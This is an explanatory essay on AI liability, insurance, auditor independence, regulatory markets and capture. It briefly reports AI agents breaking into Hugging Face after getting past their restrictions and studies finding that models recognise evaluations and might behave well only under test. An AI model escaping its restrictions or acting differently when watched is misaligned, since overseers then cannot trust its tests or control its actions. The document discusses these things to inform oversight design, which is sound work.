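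The insurer therefore has to tell basic care from high care fairly reliably before any accident happens. If its inspectors mistook basic care for high care one time in four, the average premium with basic care would fall to $87.5m. The total would be $97.5m, and high care would no longer be the cheaper choice. The insurer also needs a reasonable estimate of how much each precaution lowers the risk, which is difficult to make for accidents that have never happened.

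A law could instead require the developer to hold $5bn of its own assets. The developer would then face the same totals of $110m and $100m without anyone inspecting its precautions. But the law would exclude any company that could not raise $5bn, and it would not help if a developer underestimated its own risk.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory cover works. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers obtain financial cover for environmental damage. Some producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the business, and pollution fell. The improvement came mostly from small companies, which had been most able to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

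Frontier developers are no longer small. In 2025, Trout asked which of them would be bankrupted by a $20bn award, a figure he chose because he thought it was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, while many of the start-ups probably could not. He counted Anthropic, then valued at about $60bn, among those at risk, though he thought it might be able to raise the money. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had cash and short-term investments worth more than six times the $20bn award.

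For companies this rich, the limit now applies only to much larger disasters. If every dollar figure in the example were 100 times larger, an accident would cost $1tn and a company with $100bn would be in the position of the firm with $1bn. It would stay at basic care even with $20bn of insurance.

Shareholders may have more to lose than victims could collect. At the price of its public offering, Anthropic was worth about $1.1tn, and a damages award that destroyed the company would cost its owners all of that. Victims would recover far less, because much of the value comes from expected profits and staff who can leave. Fear of losing the company could therefore make its owners careful even when victims would go largely unpaid. Trout cites a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this fear makes a company more careful if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but less careful if poor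 profits are. The second case applies to a developer that worries mostly about falling behind its rivals.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Developers could never pay for the worst disasters their AI systems might cause, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making them pay more for smaller ones. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) relies on punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also allow them when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, even if nobody at the company was reckless.

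Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1tn disaster. The expected loss is $100m, but the developer ignores most of that because it could not pay $1tn. Suppose the model also has a 2% chance of causing a lesser accident, with $50m of harm, through the same kind of failure. If a court added $5bn in punitive damages after the lesser accident, and the developer could pay them, the expected penalty would be 2% of $5bn, or $100m. This equals the expected loss from the disaster, so the developer would face the full expected cost.

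Unlike ordinary damages, the proposal can take effect before a disaster. It also rewards a developer for learning from small failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident resembles the cases Weil has in mind because the agents got past their restrictions and might have done much more damage elsewhere.

But the court has to estimate how likely the disaster was. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $50bn instead of $5bn, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The scheme also needs a victim, so nobody could sue over an agent that the developer catches just before it escapes. And if some disasters would come without smaller accidents first, the developer would never pay for the risk of those disasters.

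American constitutional law is another obstacle to large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A punitive award of $5bn for $50m of harm would be 100 times the compensation. The prospect of such an award would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle them quietly.

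### When insurers reduce harm

Weil treats companies' inability to pay as the central problem. Trout once did too, but now thinks other problems matter more. He doesn't think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash.

His framework compares how companies behave with insurance to how they would have behaved without it. Insurance creates moral hazard, so an insurer must more than offset that to make a company more careful than it would have been uninsured. This is possible only if something was already distorting the company's choices. A well-informed developer that could pay every claim and faced full liability would already take the right amount of care, so an insurer could not improve on it.

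Trout thinks insurers can correct distortions such as overconfidence about rare disasters and managers' focus on the next few quarters. A premium is due this year even if the accident would come in ten years, after the managers have left. Insurers also have to consider rare losses. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. Trout expects insurance to help less with the race to launch first, because a fair premium leaves a developer with the same trade-off between speed and expected losses. An insurer can, however, refuse to cover developers who fall below a minimum standard.

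Insurers in other industries have a mixed record of reducing harm. American car insurers paid for a research institute that developed crash tests, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. But Trout cites strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and research showing that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have tended to coach them more in avoiding lawsuits than in treating staff well.

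Trout concludes from this record that insurers do more to reduce risk when their clients are large businesses, because an inspection costs little compared with the premium. They also do more when a single claim could be enormous, because waiting for accident data would be too risky. Clear and strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. An insurer with few competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, because fewer rivals can copy the results.

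These conditions lead him to favour a narrow mandate. Developers would have to insure against catastrophic harm to outsiders, but not against routine harm to customers, which the market already discourages. They could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers, since this would amount to insuring themselves. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Because members would help pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to check the others' precautions. A mutual could also fund research that no developer would pay for alone, such as the $50m safety technique in the earlier example.

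A mutual also has weaknesses. Its members would all want low premiums, so they could agree on lenient standards. They may also share an optimism about their technology, with no rival insurer to offer a second opinion. Most importantly, a mutual that owes at most $20bn has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20bn or $1tn. Trout responds that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of larger ones. This seems plausible for a failure of containment, but less so for dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

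Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from a mandate, though he states that it did not fund the research. His argument looks less self-serving because he prefers a mutual to ordinary commercial insurers.

### Lessons from cyber and nuclear insurance

Insurance against hacking is the least encouraging precedent. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that this insurance has done little to improve companies' security and has sometimes made it worse. After a breach, an insurer often sends in lawyers first. The lawyers hire the technical investigators so that legal privilege keeps the findings out of court, and they may tell the investigators not to write a full report. This lowers the damages the company is likely to pay, but the company and everyone else learn less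 about preventing future breaches.

The objection is serious because an insurer in these cases does its job well when it reduces claims, and hiding evidence can be cheaper than reducing harm. Trout accepts the criticism and replies that strict liability would give developers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. That is true, but a developer would still gain by hiding evidence that its model caused the harm.

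*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers should require a structured technical report before settling a major claim, and should test AI systems regularly instead of relying on questionnaires. Either change would help with the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, but an insurer that acted alone might lose customers to less demanding competitors.

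Nuclear power is a better precedent, though an imperfect one. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American operators to buy private insurance and committed the government to covering some of the losses above it. Congress later replaced most of the government's cover with a scheme in which all reactor operators contribute after a large accident. Private insurance and the shared scheme together provide roughly $16bn. Private insurers inspect the plants and adjust premiums according to what they find. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs.

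Compulsory insurance had been in force for more than 20 years before the accident and did not prevent it. Safety improved afterwards, but we cannot credit the insurers alone, because the operators' own inspection body and a stricter federal regulator were also working to improve it. Trout notes that the government had charged nearly flat rates for its share of the cover, which gave operators no reward for extra care. The act also limits what operators owe, so if an accident cost more than the scheme could pay, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

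### Liability policy in 2026

The American administration has shown more interest in lawsuits than in new rules. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences for those who failed to.

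Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Courts have also not settled how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its deployer, the business or person who puts it to use. If a retailer's AI agent breaks into a supplier's computers, the developer can blame the retailer for giving the agent too much access, and the retailer can blame the developer for building a model that misused that access.

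How courts divide liability between developers and deployers affects how much care a developer takes. In the worked example, the developer chose high care only if an accident would cost it more than $4bn. If courts made deployers pay more than 60% of a $10bn loss, the developer's share would fall below $4bn and it would return to basic care. The deployer would have a stronger reason to be careful, but it cannot retrain the model.

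Courts have begun to hear cases, mostly about what chatbots tell people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. The court rejected the defence that users know they should check such answers. Google both built and ran the system, so the ruling gives little help in cases where one company builds a system and another runs it. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that Google and Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used Character.ai's chatbot heavily and died by suicide. A settlement may compensate a family, but it leaves the legal question open in later cases.

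### Insurers are backing away

Most insurance policies did not mention AI when companies bought them, so they may cover AI accidents by default. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers have not charged for this risk and often don't know how much of it they carry. They cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had mature controls over autonomous agents. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI deployments, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once, the kind of simultaneous loss insurers try to avoid.

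Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. By mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions with regulators in 49 states, all for the general liability policies that businesses commonly hold. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and insurers had added few of them to customers' policies. Some of the new policies written for AI are also narrow, and may cover only a named model used for a stated purpose or exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The latter condition would seem to rule out most frontier models.

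When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the company bears more of its own risk, which may make it more careful if it is solvent. But the insurer also stops inspecting how the company uses AI, and victims go uncompensated if the company can't afford to pay them. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more concerned about the effect on business and proposes four policy changes to build an American market for AI insurance. He wants faster adoption, which could increase total harm even if insurance made each use safer. If insurance cut the harm from each use of AI by 20% but doubled the number of uses, total harm would rise by 60%.

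Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared accident data and agreed on standards. They do not expect ordinary insurers to cover the largest risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. They suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers to cover those risks, with government support for losses it could not pay.

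*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The three, who all work for the same AI insurer, argue that courts are too slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. The proposal fits the nuclear precedent well, but nuclear operators had a regulator that could close their plants, and American AI developers have no such regulator.

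### Liability as well as regulation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), supports holding AI companies liable but objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation. He had Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale in mind. He points out that aviation has both liability and regulation, and he doubts that commercial flying would be safe without detailed rules.

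Marcus had made a similar case to the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Hawley argued that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and that the threat of a $100bn lawsuit is powerful. Marcus replied that a case can take ten years or more and that old laws leave gaps. Hawley now supports both approaches.

Economic theory mostly supports Marcus. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, but that regulation is needed when companies could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers understand their own systems better than any official, but the damage from the worst accidents could exceed their assets, and victims may struggle to prove which model caused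 the harm.

A developer that expects to pay for a $5bn accident has a reason to prevent it even if no agency has told it how, so Marcus goes too far when he calls liability pointless without the right regulation. Rules matter more as the possible loss approaches what the developer can pay. They can also make lawsuits more effective, for example by requiring developers to keep records that a court could examine.

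### When no one can collect

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows that even unlimited liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Japanese law made the plant's operator, Tepco, strictly liable for the damage, with no upper limit. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥21.5tn, or nearly $190bn. Tepco could not have paid this alone. The state lent it money for compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

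Companies that expect a government rescue have less reason to be careful. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers in advance for disasters private insurers will not cover, and spend the money on safety. For a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10tn disaster, the fair charge would be $1bn a year. This would work as a tax on risk and could influence a developer while it still had money to pay. Like a court awarding Weil's punitive damages, the government would have difficulty estimating the probability, and a tenfold error in the estimate would mean a tenfold error in the charge.

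No such fund could compensate for the largest disasters. American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1tn of spare capital in 2023 to cover claims of every kind. Bloomberg Law concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale. A disaster of that size could bankrupt the developer and its insurers, overwhelm the government behind them, and leave survivors with no working court in which to sue.

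## What makes an outside auditor tell the truth?

Courts, insurers and regulators can reward a careful developer only if they can find out how careful it has been. They often rely on an outside auditor to examine an organisation and report the findings. The organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25m for auditing and $27m for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

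Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to grade them, and many mortgage securities with top grades later defaulted. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that fees influenced ratings. In one, the staff who monitored an agency's existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the staff who dealt with clients. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

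After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the American securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013, the audited party hired the auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

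Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. A plant could use the same audit firm for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors could not have taken all the samples for the lower price.

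The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. The researchers left 240 in the existing system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one for 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plants.
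- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors had apparently invented passing figures that were not so low as to look odd.

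Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference came from a few extreme readings in the old system, and the gap shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance.

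The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over. Accurate reports gave a plant little reason to clean up unless a serious penalty was likely to follow. The team's longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds a preliminary result from a separate part of the project, in which doubling government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no clear fall in pollution.

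### Which change made auditors honest?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, rechecks and the accuracy bonus each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison.

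Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining. Nor did extra income simply make firms more honest, since they would then have reported more honestly under both systems.

An invented example shows why the changes probably needed one another. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10m from a client over several years, but only if its reports are favourable, and would lose $30m of other business if someone caught it lying. Lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is more than one in three.

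If an outside body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the $10m no longer depends on the report. The auditor could still save $1m by skipping the tests, but would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above one in 30. Without rechecks, it could take the fee and do nothing. Rechecks alone would also be weak, because clients would still prefer lenient auditors.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. The benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

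### Regulatory markets

The Gujarat auditors used standard methods to measure known pollutants. AI auditors still have to invent many of their methods, and an auditor whose clients are assigned at random cannot win more clients by inventing a better test.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose using competition to encourage such inventions. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry lets companies make decisions that belong to elected governments. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate.

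In a regulatory market, government sets the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to oversee companies. Hadfield and Clark use the risk that terrorists could use a frontier model to make biological weapons as an example. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome. In this case, a private regulator must provide high confidence that skilled testers cannot get the model to give terrorists significant help.
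2. Companies and nonprofits apply for licences, and a group of experts judges whether their testing methods are good enough.
3. Every frontier developer must hire a licensed private regulator. It can choose which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and tests the developer's models. The government may also authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government checks the private regulators' results and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their licences.

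Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence would set a minimum standard of protection. They could also work across borders, so a developer might hire one regulator licensed in several countries instead of meeting a separate set of technical rules in each.

The developer still chooses and pays its private regulator, so the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat remains. The scheme therefore depends on the government overseeing the private regulators well. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and cite as a warning the credit-rating agencies, which the law shielded from liability for their mistakes. They think a government could more easily oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies, and that private regulators would expose rivals who cheated.

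Those advantages are smaller for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. Even with ten developers and five private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average. A regulator that lost a client by being strict might lose half its income.

### Paying regulators when they find nothing

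A government could weaken this conflict by paying private regulators itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing so. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government withdraws it from any regulator that misses an unsafe company.

In the model, a regulator first decides whether to be thorough or cursory. Being thorough costs 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a cursory regulator detects nothing. Two competing AI companies see how thorough the regulator is, then decide whether to take precautions. The table gives the regulator's average profit when the government payment is 1.2.

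| What the companies do | Bounty: thorough regulator | Bounty: cursory regulator | Vigilant payment: thorough regulator | Vigilant payment: cursory regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take precautions only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most. Under a bounty, a thorough regulator scares companies into being careful, then loses money because it has nobody to catch. It starts making only cursory checks, and the companies stop taking precautions.

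With the vigilant payment, a thorough regulator keeps the 1.2 it is paid and makes a profit of 0.2, while a cursory regulator loses the payment because unsafe companies get past it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here.

The other rows show the limits of the vigilant payment. If companies always take precautions, a cursory regulator earns 1.2 for doing nothing, so regulators may grow complacent until companies start skipping precautions again. If companies never take precautions, even a thorough regulator often fails to catch one of them and loses the payment. Bova and colleagues regard this as partly useful, because it discourages private regulators from slowing companies down when oversight would not change their behaviour.

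The government also has to discover what the regulator missed, and the model assumes it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability *d*, and that the payment is *g*. When companies take precautions only under a thorough regulator, a cursory one earns *g*(1 − *d*) and a thorough one earns *g* − 1. Being thorough pays more only if *d* is greater than 1/*g*. The government would therefore have to discover more than 83% of misses with a payment of 1.2, but only just over 20% with a payment of 5. Generous pay can make up for weak checking, but only if the government finds some of the misses.

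Bova and colleagues add that a bounty gives regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem because it rewarded accuracy, so an auditor could earn as much for an honest report on a clean plant as for one on a dirty plant.

### Who would choose, pay and check AI auditors?

California has adopted a voluntary version of private oversight. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill became law on 9 September 2026. When the governor signed it, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it would take effect on 1 January 2027 and create "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the scheme, and the assessors must have suitable expertise. Before the bill passed, McNerney's office also said that assessors would have to remain independent of the organisations they assess.

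An earlier version, from January, went further and would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version in which the commission would also have set procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration.

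As drafted in 2025, a related California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A public register would help exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not change who hires them.

| System | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely |
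| Gujarat's new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| Regulatory market | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government |
| California's SB 813 | Presumably the developer, if it takes part | Probably the developer | A state agency directs the scheme |

In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects a bad assessment can stay out. Customers or insurers could press developers to take part by insisting on an assessment, but developers would then have a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Illinois's SB 315 and other laws on outside audits could have the same problem. If a developer can replace an auditor who reports bad news, a legal duty to be audited would recreate the old Gujarat system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors.

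Even an independent auditor may miss the most worrying evidence if it sees only what the company sends. Embedded evaluators, the outsiders to whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in 2026, could solve this problem. But the companies made these promises voluntarily, so they can decide whom to admit and what to show them. An evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason to be tactful even if the company pays nothing. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their cooperation.

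Under a stronger arrangement, all frontier developers would pay a levy, which a public body would use to assign and pay evaluators. A second team would repeat some of their work. Assignments would probably need to last several years, because evaluators take time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about accountants learning a client's books. The public body would also need protection from industry pressure, or the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the agency that appoints it.

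### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees sometimes know what an auditor has missed. Since 2010, American law has let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, reward people who report violations of securities law. If a case leads to penalties of more than $1m, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2bn to 444 people.

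These totals show that people use the scheme, but not how much fraud it prevents. Better evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, they could often claim a share of the money recovered for the government. Health care differs in many other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter.

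AI staff who report dangers have some protection but little prospect of a reward. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not pay employees for reporting.

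Protection from dismissal may not be enough when staff hold valuable shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements stated that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

Copying the SEC's percentages would not solve this problem either. SB 53 caps fines at $1m per violation, so a 30% reward for exposing one would be at most $300,000, about a fifth of OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee. A reward large enough to matter would require much larger fines or a separate fund.

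Employees can already seek an SEC reward if they report that a developer misled investors about its safety practices. The reward scheme became more relevant to Anthropic when it sold shares to the public. But the scheme covers violations of securities law, so an employee could earn nothing for reporting a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

### Repeating a test is not enough

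In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. AI evaluators can similarly save a copy of a model and have another team run the same tests, which would expose an auditor who had invented the results. But if neither team tests for a particular danger, both can honestly report finding nothing.

Hadfield and Clark report that a Chinese standard for generative AI requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Anyone with the questions can check the score, but the score is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it works as an agent for several hours. Developers can also train a model to do well on questions like these without making it safer in other ways.

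A model may also behave differently during a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but a model that behaves well only when tested could pass every repetition of the test and still be dangerous in use.

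Polluters have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In Gujarat, plants knew when auditors would visit and could run their cleaning equipment that day, which is one reason the rechecks were unannounced. For AI, the nearest equivalent to these checks would be to examine records of real use while protecting users' privacy. That method can't help before release, when a developer most needs to know whether a model is safe.

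Given these limits, an accuracy bonus for AI auditors suits claims that a second team can verify, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported or cut off a test environment from the internet. But a large bonus for those claims would draw auditors away from searching for unfamiliar dangers, just as a bonus for new features drew the engineer in the earlier example away from safety tests. It would be better to pay a separate team a fixed fee for that search and judge the team by the quality of its methods, because a report of no danger could mean either that the model is safe or that the team did not know where to look.

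## What would lead regulators to act in the public's interest?

A public body that assigned and paid AI auditors would remove the auditors' reason to please developers, but its officials would still have interests of their own. They want to secure their budget, get a good next job, avoid blame and keep the favour of the politicians who can promote or dismiss them. Even officials who care deeply about safety have these interests, since their agency needs a budget to protect anyone.

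The American Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could choose a different regulator by changing its type of licence. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest American bank ever to fail, supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's fee income. An examiner who was strict with Washington Mutual risked driving away a bank whose fees helped pay the office's staff. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

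### How an industry can win over its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule lets five companies charge 100 million customers an extra $1 each. Each company gains $20m and can afford lobbyists, while few customers would give up an afternoon to save $1. Stigler thought established companies especially valued rules that kept new competitors out.

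Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, can happen even without a deal between officials and companies. Officials may depend on companies for information, staff and eventually ideas about what matters. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make AI prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than officials, and concentrated resources. Bova and colleagues add that the people qualified to regulate AI are often those qualified to build it, so both groups may share blind spots.

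Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, media companies and much of health care. These groups could press a regulator to block useful products that compete with them, and the regulator's decisions might look like caution.

Almost any rule helps somebody, so people can allege capture whenever they dislike a rule. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that an accuser should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought this change and plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having, from strong capture, which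 leaves the public worse off than no regulation would and is the only case in which abolishing the rules makes sense.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, shows how hard this standard is to meet. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor negotiated changes that cut the maximums to $1m and $3m. Policy moved in the direction the companies had lobbied for, but the governor may have wanted New York's law to match California's. An accuser would also have to show that larger fines would have served the public better.

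### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

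| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and similar advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or promoting sympathetic academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

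Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that company influence would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had worried about strict rules that shut out competitors. The possibility of companies using AI rules against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

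These counts reflect what informed outsiders had noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and people from the companies might have described the same meetings differently.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American government consultations and proposed rules about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. We would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

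This is good evidence against one form of capture, but we can learn little from it about private meetings, or about what companies choose to withhold, which came up in nine of the interviews. Tran and colleagues also measured what people sent to officials, not what effect it had. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

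Companies now spend much more on politics than they did when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to about $1.8m in 2024. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started with more than $100m promised by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20m gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

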